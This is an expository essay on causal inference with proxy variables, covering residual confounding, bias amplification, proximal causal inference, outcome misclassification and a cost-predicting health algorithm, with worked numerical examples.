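Adjusting for the proxy is enough if the remainder is unrelated to the treatment and the proxy is related to the outcome only through its relation to Z. Assigning the treatment on the proxy guarantees the first condition, but the condition can also hold when nobody used the proxy to assign treatment. Suppose an education ministry gives extra teachers to schools in poor districts, and an economist uses each school's average ability as a proxy for each pupil's ability. Pupils' differences from their school's average sum to zero within each school, and all pupils in a school get the same treatment, so the differences are unrelated to the treatment. This is Berkson error, which is as harmless here as in a linear dose–response relation if the averages are accurate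 and classmates' ability does not itself affect a pupil's results.

Even if the proxy meets the condition, a linear regression that adds it as one more term will not give the right average effect when ability is worth more to people with a degree than to people without one.

### Whether an imperfect control is better than none

Most proxies meet none of these conditions, so researchers have to decide whether to use them anyway. Econometricians argued about this in the 1970s. *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement* (McCallum, 1972) and *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables* (Wickens, 1972) reached the same answer. *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation* (Aigner, 1974) summarises it as the rule that anyone who wants to minimise bias should always use the proxy, however poor it is. The formula for residual confounding gives the same result, since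 (1 − k)/(1 − ka²) is never greater than 1.

De Luna and colleagues cite Frost (1979), in *Proxy variables and specification bias*, for the opposite warning, that a substitute variable can increase the bias. Both can be right, because the formula assumes classical error. Suppose that the proxy contains no noise at all but the treatment affects it:

W = Z + d · treatment.

Substituting Z = W − d · treatment into the equation for the outcome gives

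outcome = (β − bd) · treatment + b · W + u.

Adjusting for W changes the bias from ab to −bd, which is larger in magnitude whenever d is larger than a. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the bias goes from +0.30 to −0.40.

When the errors have no such link to the treatment or the outcome, including every available proxy for a single unobserved variable minimises the bias in the other coefficients, as Bollinger and Minier (2015) prove in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*. Any smaller set leaves at least as much bias in the same direction. This undermines a common robustness check, in which researchers try one proxy after another and are reassured if the result survives. If every estimate is biased upward, their agreement is weak evidence of the true effect. Bollinger and Minier reanalysed economic growth across countries, using literacy and primary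 and secondary school enrolment as proxies for workforce skills. They could not distinguish the association between investment and growth from zero, although earlier checks had suggested it was robust.

Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, give a method for calculating intervals that must contain the true coefficients, provided the analyst can set a lower bound on the correlation between the proxy and the true variable.

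Epidemiologists had their own version of the optimistic rule. Greenland argued in 1980 that when a confounder is binary and its measurement error is nondifferential, adjusting for the recorded version gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the true effect. Other researchers relied on this for three decades without a proof. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved it for a binary treatment, provided the confounder affects the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people, and showed that it can fail otherwise.

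Ogburn and VanderWeele use the example of type 2 diabetes and its effect on high blood pressure, with thiazide, a blood pressure drug, as the confounder. Thiazide lowers blood pressure in most people, but it also raises blood sugar, and in people with diabetes it might make high blood pressure more likely. In a made-up table with this sort of reversal, the true risk ratio is 1.246 and the unadjusted ratio is 1.244, but adjusting for a misclassified confounder worsens the estimate to 1.203. There was almost no confounding to begin with, so the table proves that the rule has exceptions but doesn't show that they cause large errors. Ogburn and VanderWeele expect no such reversals in most applications. Their proof also needs no condition on direction if the researcher only wants the effect among people who were treated.

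They doubted that researchers could check the condition, because the true confounder is unobserved. But researchers can check it when all three variables are binary. Nondifferential error shrinks the difference that the confounder makes to the outcome in both treatment groups, and if it reverses the sign in one group, it also does so in the other. So if the recorded confounder is associated with the outcome in the same direction in both groups, the true one is too. *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder* (Peña, Balgi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Peña proved this the year before.

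Ogburn and VanderWeele had already extended the rule to confounders with more than two ordered levels, such as mild, moderate and severe illness. Peña and colleagues extend it further, to treatments with more than two levels, such as different doses of a drug. They require that the average outcome consistently rises (or consistently falls) with the confounder under both treatments being compared, and that one treatment becomes more common as the confounder rises while the other becomes less common. They also require that each level is recorded correctly more often than as any other level, and that larger mistakes are no more common than smaller ones. Under these conditions, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect. So if adjusting for the proxy lowers the estimate, the adjusted estimate is an upper bound on the true effect, even when the error rates are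 unknown.

Peña and colleagues' conditions are much harder to satisfy for confounders with unordered categories. In their example, neighbourhood affects children's mathematics results, parents' education is the confounder, and parents' occupation is its proxy. Each level of education must be equally common. Parents at each level must favour one neighbourhood and one occupation, with the same strength at every level, and be equally likely to end up in any of the others. Real towns do not meet these conditions. Peña and colleagues prove that small departures need not change the order of the three estimates, but they also supply code that constructs counterexamples when the conditions fail.

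Kottler and Cochran conclude that adjusting directly for a proxy may be unreliable, because the conditions it requires are often restrictive or impossible to test. That seems right for unordered categories, but for a single ordered confounder with nondifferential error, the conditions are plausible in many studies and adjusting will usually help. The more serious difficulty is that studies rarely have only one confounder.

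### A second confounder

Steiner and Kim add an unobserved confounder that is unrelated to Z. Let c be the bias that it would cause alone. Without adjustment, the total bias is ab + c. After adjustment for W, it is

(ab(1 − k) + c)/(1 − ka²).

The adjustment removes some of the bias due to Z, but it also enlarges c by dividing it by a number less than 1. Steiner and Kim call this bias amplification. Suppose that where people grew up explains most of the differences in their schooling, and motivation explains some of the rest. Among people from the same place, motivation explains a larger share of the differences in schooling, so comparing only these people mixes more of the effect of motivation into the estimated effect of schooling.

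If both biases have the same sign, adjustment increases the total bias when c/ab is greater than (1 − a²)/a². For a = 0.1, the hidden confounder would have to cause about a hundred times as much bias as Z, so there is little cause for concern. For a = 0.9, it would only have to cause about a quarter as much. The condition does not depend on the proxy's reliability, so noise in W can reduce the harm or benefit of adjustment but cannot turn one into the other.

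Variables that strongly affect the treatment and barely affect the outcome are therefore bad controls. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment just reduces precision when no confounding remains, as Cinelli and colleagues describe, but it amplifies the bias from any confounding that does remain. Comparisons of twins carry the same risk because they remove most of the differences in schooling, so any differences in ability between twins can bias the estimate more.

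Suppose instead that the two biases have opposite signs. Z causes a bias of +0.30, as before, but the hidden confounder causes one of −0.20. The biases partly cancel, so the unadjusted estimate is too high by 0.10. The table shows the results after adjustment.

| Reliability of the proxy for Z | Bias after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1 (Z itself) | −0.31 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 |
| 0.33 | 0 |

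Adjusting for a perfectly measured Z triples the size of the bias, because the two errors partly cancel and the adjustment removes one of them. Adjusting for a proxy with a reliability of 0.5 leaves less bias than not adjusting, and much less than adjusting for a perfect measure. Steiner and Kim prove that this can happen in general. Ogburn and VanderWeele found something similar in their made-up table, where the bias shrank to zero as the share of people whose record correctly showed the confounder fell from 100% to 68%.

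These results count against the common advice to adjust for every variable recorded before the treatment. They are not a reason to prefer bad measurements, because an analyst would have to know the size of the hidden bias to choose the best reliability, and could then subtract that bias directly. Steiner and Kim think that analysts can sometimes do better with partial knowledge. For example, analysts may know that all the likely confounders push the estimate upward, and that none of the controls affects the treatment strongly while barely affecting the outcome. Without such knowledge, a drop in the estimate after adjustment is not evidence that it is closer to the truth.

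### Test scores and the return to schooling

The debate in economics over proxies for ability involves nearly all of these problems. In Griliches's illustration, the true return to a year of school is 10%, the correlation between schooling and ability is 0.5, and leaving ability out raises the estimate to 12.5%. Controlling for an IQ score with a reliability of 0.7 would leave (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7 × 0.25) = 36% of the bias, for an estimate of 10.9%.

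If similar values held in his survey data, we could roughly estimate how much ability bias was left. Adding IQ lowered the age-based estimate by 0.8 of a percentage point and the experience-based one by 0.6. If each drop was 64% of the ability bias, about 0.5 and 0.3 of a point remained. Both are small compared with the gap of more than four points between the two sets of estimates. Blackburn and Neumark's results also fit the formula, since allowing for error in their ability proxies lowered the estimated return further.

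Whether IQ could ever be a sufficient control depends on what determines people's schooling. De Luna and colleagues object to the use of IQ in place of ability in a well-known econometrics textbook by Wooldridge. They argue that people stay in school because of their ability, not because of their IQ score, so ability still predicts schooling among people with the same score. This seems right for most people in wage surveys. In a country that admitted pupils to high school purely by exam, the exam score would come closer to being a sufficient control, but even there pupils could decline a place or drop out.

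Schooling may affect scores from late tests. Noise in the score makes the estimated return to schooling too high, while any effect of schooling on the score lowers the estimate. In Griliches's illustration, with the same amount of noise, the two errors would cancel if each year of school raised scores by about 1.4 points. A bigger effect would make the estimate too low.

Neither defect easily explains why the usual ability proxies accounted for so little of the gap that Kejriwal and colleagues found between the ordinary regression estimate and their own, much lower one. Suppose the proxies accounted for a tenth of the gap. If ability were the only confounder and had a correlation of 0.5 with schooling, the formula would give a reliability of about 0.13 for the tests, far below the 0.7 that Griliches estimated for IQ. More likely, the tests don't measure something else that keeps people in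 school and raises their wages, such as motivation, or the lower estimate is itself wrong. A better IQ test would not help much in either case.

A more accurate measure of ability could make the estimate worse, because surveys also record schooling with error. That error lowers the estimated return, while ability bias raises it. Here are the estimates for Griliches's illustration (where the true return is 10%), both when schooling is recorded accurately and when its recorded value has a reliability of 0.9.

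| Control for ability | Schooling recorded accurately | Schooling recorded with error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| IQ score with reliability 0.7 | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Ability itself | 10.0% | 8.7% |

When schooling is measured accurately, a better control for ability brings the estimate closer to the truth. When schooling is measured with error, controlling for the noisy IQ score gives a better estimate than controlling for ability itself or ignoring ability, and those two estimates are about equally wrong. An economist who replaced the IQ score with a perfect test of ability would therefore also need to correct the schooling records.

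## Recovering the effect from a known error rate or from two proxies

Researchers can sometimes remove all the residual confounding without measuring the confounder better. To do this, they need to know how often the proxy is wrong or have a second proxy that is wrong for different reasons.

### Known error rates

Suppose that half of 2,000 patients are severely ill and the rest are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug has no effect on survival, so 50% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones die whether or not they take it. Severity is the confounder, and its proxy is the hospital's record, which lists every patient as severe or mild but misclassifies 20% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

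In this hospital, 42% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients die, so the drug seems to raise the death rate by 24 percentage points. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces the difference to about 15 points, but it should be zero.

Pearl describes a correction called matrix adjustment, which he adapts from the epidemiologists Greenland and Lash. It uses the error rates to work out how many patients in each group were really severely ill. Let ε be the share of severe cases that the records miss, and δ the share of mild cases that they list as severe. If the error is nondifferential, then in every group, such as treated patients who died,

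recorded severe = (1 − ε) · truly severe + δ · truly mild.

The truly mild patients are everyone in the group who is not truly severe, so we can solve for the number we want:

truly severe = (recorded severe − δ · total) / (1 − ε − δ).

Of the 420 treated patients who died, the records list 322 as severe. Subtracting 10% of 420 from 322 leaves 280, and dividing by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 gives 400 patients who were actually severe. The table shows the same calculation for all four groups.

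| Group | Total | Recorded severe | Truly severe | Truly mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, died | 420 | 322 | 400 | 20 |
| Treated, survived | 580 | 338 | 400 | 180 |
| Untreated, died | 180 | 88 | 100 | 80 |
| Untreated, survived | 820 | 152 | 100 | 720 |

We can now adjust for severity in the usual way. Among severe patients, 400 of 800 died with the drug and 100 of 200 died without it, which is 50% in both cases. Among mild patients, the death rate is 10% with or without the drug, so the estimated effect is zero. We still don't know whether any particular patient was severely ill, but we only need the numbers in each group to adjust for severity.

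A confounder with more levels gives one equation per level, and solving them means inverting a matrix of error rates. The same method handles errors in the recorded treatment or outcome. If the error is differential, as it would be if staff went back and corrected the files of patients who died, each group needs its own error rates.

The correction fails when ε and δ add up to 1. If the records missed 90% of severe cases and listed 10% of mild cases as severe, every patient would have a 10% chance of a "severe" record, whatever their condition. The records would then carry no information about severity, and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

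The formula is also unreliable when its divisor is close to zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. With the original error rates, chance errors in the records would typically throw off the estimate of 400 by about 12. If both error rates were 45%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the typical error would be about 100. The estimate would then often exceed 420, which is impossible because it counts the severely ill among only 420 patients.

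Wrong error rates produce a wrong answer even in a very large sample. Researchers who thought the records missed only 10% of severe cases would divide by 0.8 instead of 0.7 and conclude that the drug raises the death rate by about 7 points. The data can rule out some wrong rates. The records list 77% of the treated patients who died as severe, which could hardly happen if the records missed more than 23% of severe cases. Pearl notes that when the assumed rates conflict with the data in this way, the formula returns impossible probabilities, which shows that the rates are wrong. An assumed rate of 10% gives possible probabilities, so this check would not detect the error.

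The error rates usually have to come from outside the main data. Researchers can measure the confounder accurately in a subsample, or try a range of plausible error rates and report the resulting range of effects. Pearl prefers to describe the error by how often each true value is recorded wrongly, because he expects those rates to carry over better across populations. The reverse rates, such as the share of patients recorded as mild who are really severely ill, also depend on how common severe illness is.

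### Two proxies in a linear model

When nobody knows the error rates, a second proxy can take their place. Let X be the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the unobserved confounder, and let W and V be two proxies for it:

Y = β · X + b · Z + u

W = Z + error

V = Z + a separate error.

Pearl gives a formula for the effect in this case. To derive it, subtract the treatment's effect from the outcome, which leaves Y − β · X = b · Z + u. If u is unrelated to X and W, the covariance of this remainder with X is b · cov(X, Z), and its covariance with W is b · cov(W, Z). Dividing one by the other removes b:

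cov(X, Y − βX) / cov(W, Y − βX) = cov(X, Z) / cov(W, Z).

We can't observe the right-hand side, because it involves Z. But if the error in V is unrelated to X and W, we can replace Z with V without changing either covariance. The right-hand side is then cov(X, V)/cov(W, V), which we can estimate. Solving for β gives

β = [cov(X,Y) · cov(W,V) − cov(W,Y) · cov(X,V)] / [var(X) · cov(W,V) − cov(X,W) · cov(X,V)].

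In the earlier example of residual confounding, the treatment had no effect, a unit of the confounder raised the treatment by 0.6 and the outcome by 0.5, and the confounder and the treatment both had a variance of 1. The covariances are therefore

- cov(X,Y) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- cov(W,Y) = 0.50
- cov(X,W) = cov(X,V) = 0.60
- cov(W,V) = 1.

The estimate is (0.30 × 1 − 0.50 × 0.60)/(1 − 0.60 × 0.60) = 0/0.64 = 0, which is correct.

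The reliabilities of the proxies don't appear in the formula, because independent noise increases a proxy's variance but not its covariance with anything else. If V has a reliability of 0.7 and W has a reliability of 0.5, an ordinary regression that adjusts for V alone gives a false effect of 0.12. Adding W to that regression only reduces the false effect to 0.10, so the formula's improvement comes from how it uses W. But with 1,000 people, the formula's standard error is about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for the regression that adjusts for V alone, so it would need nearly twice as many people for equal precision.

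The derivation also places different conditions on the two proxies. The error in W may be related to the treatment, but W may be related to the outcome only through the confounder and the treatment. The error in V may be related to the outcome, but not to the treatment or to W. A test taken after finishing school can therefore serve as W even if schooling raises scores, but it can't serve as V.

In Griliches's data, the test of knowledge about the world of work could serve as W and the IQ score as V. But knowing about the world of work might itself help people earn more, which would bias the estimate. If each unit of W raised the outcome by 0.1 in the example above, the estimate would be −0.09 instead of zero.

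### Proximal causal inference

Proximal causal inference extends this idea to nonlinear relations. Kuroki and Pearl (2014) showed that researchers can sometimes recover the error rates from two proxies and then apply matrix adjustment. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2017) proved that researchers can recover the effect without the error rates, even when no amount of data would be enough to find them. The method also allows one proxy to have its own connection with the outcome.

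Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference*, call the two proxies the treatment confounding proxy (W here) and the outcome confounding proxy (V here). Given the confounder and the treatment, the treatment confounding proxy must be independent of the outcome. Given the confounder alone, the outcome confounding proxy must be independent of both the treatment and the other proxy. A noisy measurement of the confounder can serve as either proxy if it affects nothing and its errors are independent.

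Suppose the hospital also runs a blood test, which comes back high for 70% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The researchers know neither these figures nor the error rates of the records. They use the record as the treatment confounding proxy, so it doesn't matter if doctors read it before prescribing the drug. They use the blood test as the outcome confounding proxy, so doctors must not act on its result.

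| Group | High blood test | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recorded severe | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| Treated, recorded mild | 43.5% | 28.8% |
| Untreated, recorded severe | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Untreated, recorded mild | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Among treated patients, the rate of high blood tests is 25 points higher in those recorded as severe than in those recorded as mild, and the death rate is 20 points higher. Both differences arise only because a larger share of the first group is severely ill, so the death rate rises by 0.8 points for each one-point rise in the rate of high tests. Across the hospital, 45% of patients have a high test. If everyone got the drug, we would expect a death rate of 28.8 + 0.8 × (45 − 43.5) = 30%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 12.1 + 0.8 × (45 − 22.6) = 30%. The estimated effect is again zero, this time without using the error rates.

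The rule that converts blood test results into death rates is called a bridge function. In this example it is −0.06 + 0.8 × (1 if the test is high, 0 if not), for both treated and untreated patients. Averaged over patients of the same severity, it gives the right death rate, 10% for mild cases and 50% for severe ones, which is enough to adjust for severity. It doesn't work as a prediction for one patient, since it gives anyone with a low test a −6% chance of dying.

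With yes-or-no variables, the method needs the two proxies to be correlated within each treatment group and the confounder to have no more than two levels. Researchers can check the first condition but not the second. Suppose patients could be mildly, moderately or severely ill, with high blood tests in 20%, 45% and 70% of cases and death rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. A group of moderate cases and a group split evenly between mild and severe cases would both have 45% high tests. But 20% of the first group would die and 30% of the second, so no bridge function based on this test could be right for both.

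The completeness condition rules this out. Roughly, it requires the proxies to vary in at least as many ways as the confounder, so that any difference in the confounder shows up in the proxies. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to record many characteristics of each patient before treatment.

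With continuous variables, finding the bridge function requires solving an integral equation, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming the bridge function is linear. They first predict V from the treatment and W, then regress the outcome on the treatment and the predicted V. With one proxy of each kind and no other covariates, this method gives the same result as the formula for β above.

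Ringlein and colleagues describe how researchers applied this method to the risk of adverse events after a new vaccine. People who see doctors readily may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to report a problem afterwards, and nobody had measured this tendency. The researchers used visits for ringworm, a fungal skin infection, as the treatment confounding proxy, and visits for injuries after vaccination as the outcome confounding proxy. The vaccine shouldn't cause injuries, and ringworm shouldn't cause the adverse events, so any association within either pair should come from people's readiness to see a doctor.

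That is plausible, but it could fail. If the vaccine made some people faint and fall, it would affect injury visits directly. The two proxies might also be related for reasons other than how readily people see a doctor. For example, wrestlers get both ringworm and injuries.

### What happens when the conditions fail

Researchers can't settle such doubts from the data alone, because the conditions on the two proxies all involve an unobserved confounder. Timing sometimes helps. A proxy recorded before the treatment can't be an effect of it, and air pollution measured after a hospital visit, an example from Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, can't have caused the visit. But timing doesn't rule out another common cause.

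Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, derived the bias in linear models when the proxies have an extra common cause, as with the wrestlers. In the example with W and V, if the covariance between the two errors is s, the estimate converges to 0.3 · s/(0.64 + s) instead of zero. Without any adjustment, it would converge to 0.30.

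| Covariance of the two errors | Estimate (true effect 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.14 |
| −0.4 | −0.50 |
| −0.6 | −4.50 |

A positive covariance, such as two tests on the same bad day might produce, makes the correction incomplete but still better than no adjustment. A negative covariance, which could arise if time spent preparing for one test came out of the time for the other, can make the estimate far worse than no adjustment. Cobzaru and colleagues prove that, if the treatment's effect doesn't vary with the confounder, the two-proxy estimate has less bias than the unadjusted one when the confounder and the extra cause both shift the proxies' association in the same direction. If they shift it in opposite directions, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

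In the preprint of the same paper, Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tentatively suggested a rule of thumb of choosing proxies that are positively associated. The table shows that a positive association isn't enough. When the errors have a covariance of −0.4, the proxies still have a covariance of 0.6, but the estimate is −0.50.

The two-proxy method can also fail when there is a second confounder that neither proxy reflects. The method then works like adjusting for a perfect measure of the first confounder, which amplifies the bias from the second. In the earlier example, where the biases from two confounders partly cancelled, the two-proxy estimate would have about three times the bias of the unadjusted estimate.

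A proxy can also violate the condition required of it. According to *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025), the bias in the linear case is the sum of two parts, one from an invalid treatment confounding proxy and one from an invalid outcome confounding proxy. The first part resembles the bias from an invalid instrumental variable, such as a compulsory-schooling law that also affected wages other than through schooling. The second part grows with the strength of the confounding, so it tends to be largest in the studies that most need the correction. In the example, if each unit of the treatment raised V by 0.2, the estimate would be −0.10, or −0.20 if the confounder affected the outcome twice as strongly.

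Researchers with several candidate proxies can still recover the effect if some are invalid. Suppose they have one valid outcome confounding proxy and five possible treatment confounding proxies, each giving its own estimate. With enough data, the estimates from valid proxies all converge to the true effect. If at least three of the five are valid, so does the median of the five estimates. Disagreement among the estimates would show that something is wrong, but agreement would be weaker evidence, as with the robustness checks that Bollinger and Minier criticise. The data also cannot show that most of the proxies are valid.

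### Catheters in intensive care

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterisation, threading a tube into the heart to monitor critically ill patients. Of 5,735 patients in intensive care, 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours. Sicker patients may have been more likely to get it, and the records may not fully show how sick they were. In an ordinary regression with many covariates, the procedure reduced survival over the next 30 days by 1.25 days on average (standard error 0.28).

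For the proximal analysis, the researchers used four blood measurements. Measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide were the treatment confounding proxies, and acidity and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) were the outcome confounding proxies. The estimated loss rose to 1.80 days (standard error 0.43), and the researchers suggest that the procedure may be more harmful than earlier work had found. But the difference between the estimates is only a little larger than the standard error of the second one, and the coefficient they cite as evidence of remaining confounding is 1.9 standard errors from zero.

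Cobzaru and colleagues then tested how much violations of the method's assumptions could change this result. They simulated many sets of unobserved confounders, five on average, and calculated the bias each set would cause. Without violations, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −2.65 to −0.94 days. When the simulated confounders were about as strongly correlated with the recorded covariates as those covariates are with each other, the interval hardly changed. When the confounders were unrelated to the covariates and the proxies also missed a large share of them, the interval widened to between −2.79 and 0.55 days, so the procedure might have helped.

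They find the first scenario more plausible because most aspects of a patient's health are connected. A confounder unrelated to the patient's condition, such as a doctor's general liking for invasive procedures, is possible, but they expect such confounders to be few and weak. They conclude that the result is probably robust.

This seems reasonable for confounders that the proxies miss. But the analysis assumes that the proxies are valid, and in particular that doctors did not base their decisions on the blood measurements. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues chose these four measurements out of ten because they were strongly correlated with both the procedure and survival. Good proxies for a patient's condition would have these correlations, but so would readings that doctors look at before deciding whether to insert a catheter. If doctors acted on the acidity reading, it is not a valid outcome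 confounding proxy, and the simulations don't include the resulting bias.

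## When the proxy is an error-prone measure of the outcome

Hospitals rarely misrecord a death, but many other outcomes are harder to measure. Researchers who want to know whether a school programme stops teenagers smoking, for example, often have to rely on what the teenagers report. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out that randomisation protects against confounding but not against errors in measuring the outcome.

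Suppose that proxy = outcome + error. In a randomised experiment, the difference in the average proxy between the two groups then converges to

effect + (average error in the treated group − average error in the control group).

The term in brackets is the bias. If every scale in a diet trial reads 2 kg too low, the errors cancel and the estimated weight loss is right. Random noise also averages out, though it makes the estimate less precise. With a reliability of 0.5, the proxy has twice the variance of the outcome, so the trial needs twice as many people to be as precise. Classical error therefore does much less harm in the outcome than in the treatment, where it shrinks the estimated effect.

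Berkson error, by contrast, biases a linear slope when it affects the outcome but not when it affects the treatment. Machine-learning predictions often have this kind of error. A model that estimates villages' wealth from satellite images tends to make poor villages look richer and rich villages look poorer than they are. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) explains that this pulls the averages of the treated and control groups towards the overall average, so the estimated effect is too small even in a randomised trial. In the simplest linear case, the estimate is the true effect multiplied by R², the share of the variance in true wealth that the predictions explain, so an R² of 0.8 would make the estimate a fifth too small.

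That calculation assumes the images reflect wealth from the treatment in the same way as any other wealth. If families spend a cash grant on food and school fees, their roofs will look the same from space and the estimated effect may be zero. If they spend it on metal roofs, the estimate may be too large. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) shows that recovering the effect depends on how well the model predicts the change due to the treatment, which researchers can't estimate from non-experimental data. High accuracy across villages is therefore weak evidence that the model will estimate the effect accurately.

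### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, sensitivity is the share of true cases that the proxy records as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it records as non-cases. If a share p of a group are true cases, the recorded share is

sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · p.

If accuracy is the same in both groups, the first term cancels when we subtract one group from the other, and

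recorded effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true effect.

The effect shrinks much as it does when the records misstate a yes-or-no treatment.

If accuracy differs between the groups, there is an extra term. With 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group,

recorded effect = (sens₀ + spec₀ − 1) · true effect + (sens₁ − sens₀) · p₁ − (spec₁ − spec₀) · (1 − p₁).

Suppose that 30% of pupils in the control group smoke and 90% of the smokers admit it, while non-smokers always answer truthfully. The anti-smoking programme makes smoking more embarrassing, so only 70% of smokers in the programme group admit it. If the programme has no effect on smoking, 27% of the control group and 21% of the programme group will say they smoke, and the programme will seem to have cut smoking by 6 percentage points. If the programme raises smoking to 33%, 23.1% of the programme group will say they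 smoke, so a programme that increased smoking by 3 points will seem to have reduced it by about 4.

Higher overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug's effect on adverse events, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. When an annotator made random errors, the estimate was 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but one missed events in the treated group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them in the control group, which gave 1.43. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise when language models grade other models' answers to different prompts.

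### When people know who got the treatment

In medical trials, error often becomes differential because the person judging the outcome knows which treatment each patient received. A neurologist who expects a drug to work may see a slight improvement in a patient's walk that a colleague blinded to the treatment would not.

According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes were on average 0.64 times as large with unblinded assessors as with blinded ones (95% interval 0.43–0.96). At that ratio, a treatment with no effect would appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about a third. But the figure comes from a single study of trials. When the review combined four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01. We would expect this if knowing which treatment a patient received mainly affects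 assessments that require judgement.

Unblinded trials may also be worse in other ways, so the cleanest comparisons use blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial. For example, Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (*The impact of blinding on the results*, 2001) had a blinded and an unblinded neurologist examine every patient in a multiple sclerosis trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* combined three studies that made within-trial comparisons and concluded with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably lead trials to overestimate benefits.

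Participants usually can't be blinded to a programme that tells them to eat better. *Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* notes that such programmes can make people more aware of what they eat, or more eager to seem compliant. These effects could bias the result in opposite directions, since people who start to notice their snacks may report more of them, while people who want to seem compliant may report fewer. *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable* therefore advises against evaluating dietary programmes on self-reports alone.

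Checking reporting error in only one group of a trial cannot rule out bias in the estimated effect. *Differential reporting of fruit and vegetable intake among youth* compared what young people in a randomised trial said they ate with their blood levels of carotenoids, pigments found in fruit and vegetables. It found greater individual reporting bias in the control group, but no sign that the programme had changed reporting in the treated group. The paper concludes that differential reporting could not have biased the estimated effect. That seems too strong, because the bias depends on the average error in both groups.

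Researchers without an accurate measure can at least calculate how large a difference in reporting would explain the whole result. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) describes a method for this by VanderWeele and Li. Suppose 27% of the control group and 21% of the programme group say they smoke, and no non-smoker claims to smoke. If the programme had no effect on smoking, it must have made smokers 22% less likely to admit it. Many people would find that plausible if the programme had spent a term telling teenagers that smoking is disgusting.

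### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The groups being compared can be defined by something other than treatment, such as race. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and they use algorithms to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The study used the algorithm's scores, its inputs and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

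The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs over the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker people usually cost more and insurers already record costs. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

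Black patients were nevertheless sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty may make appointments harder to get to, that Black patients may trust the health system less, and that doctors may treat them differently. Whatever the cause, cost understated Black patients' need more than White patients', so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would do the same.

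To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health that year, which nobody could have known in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients each one placed above the 97th percentile.

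| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group, which then accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

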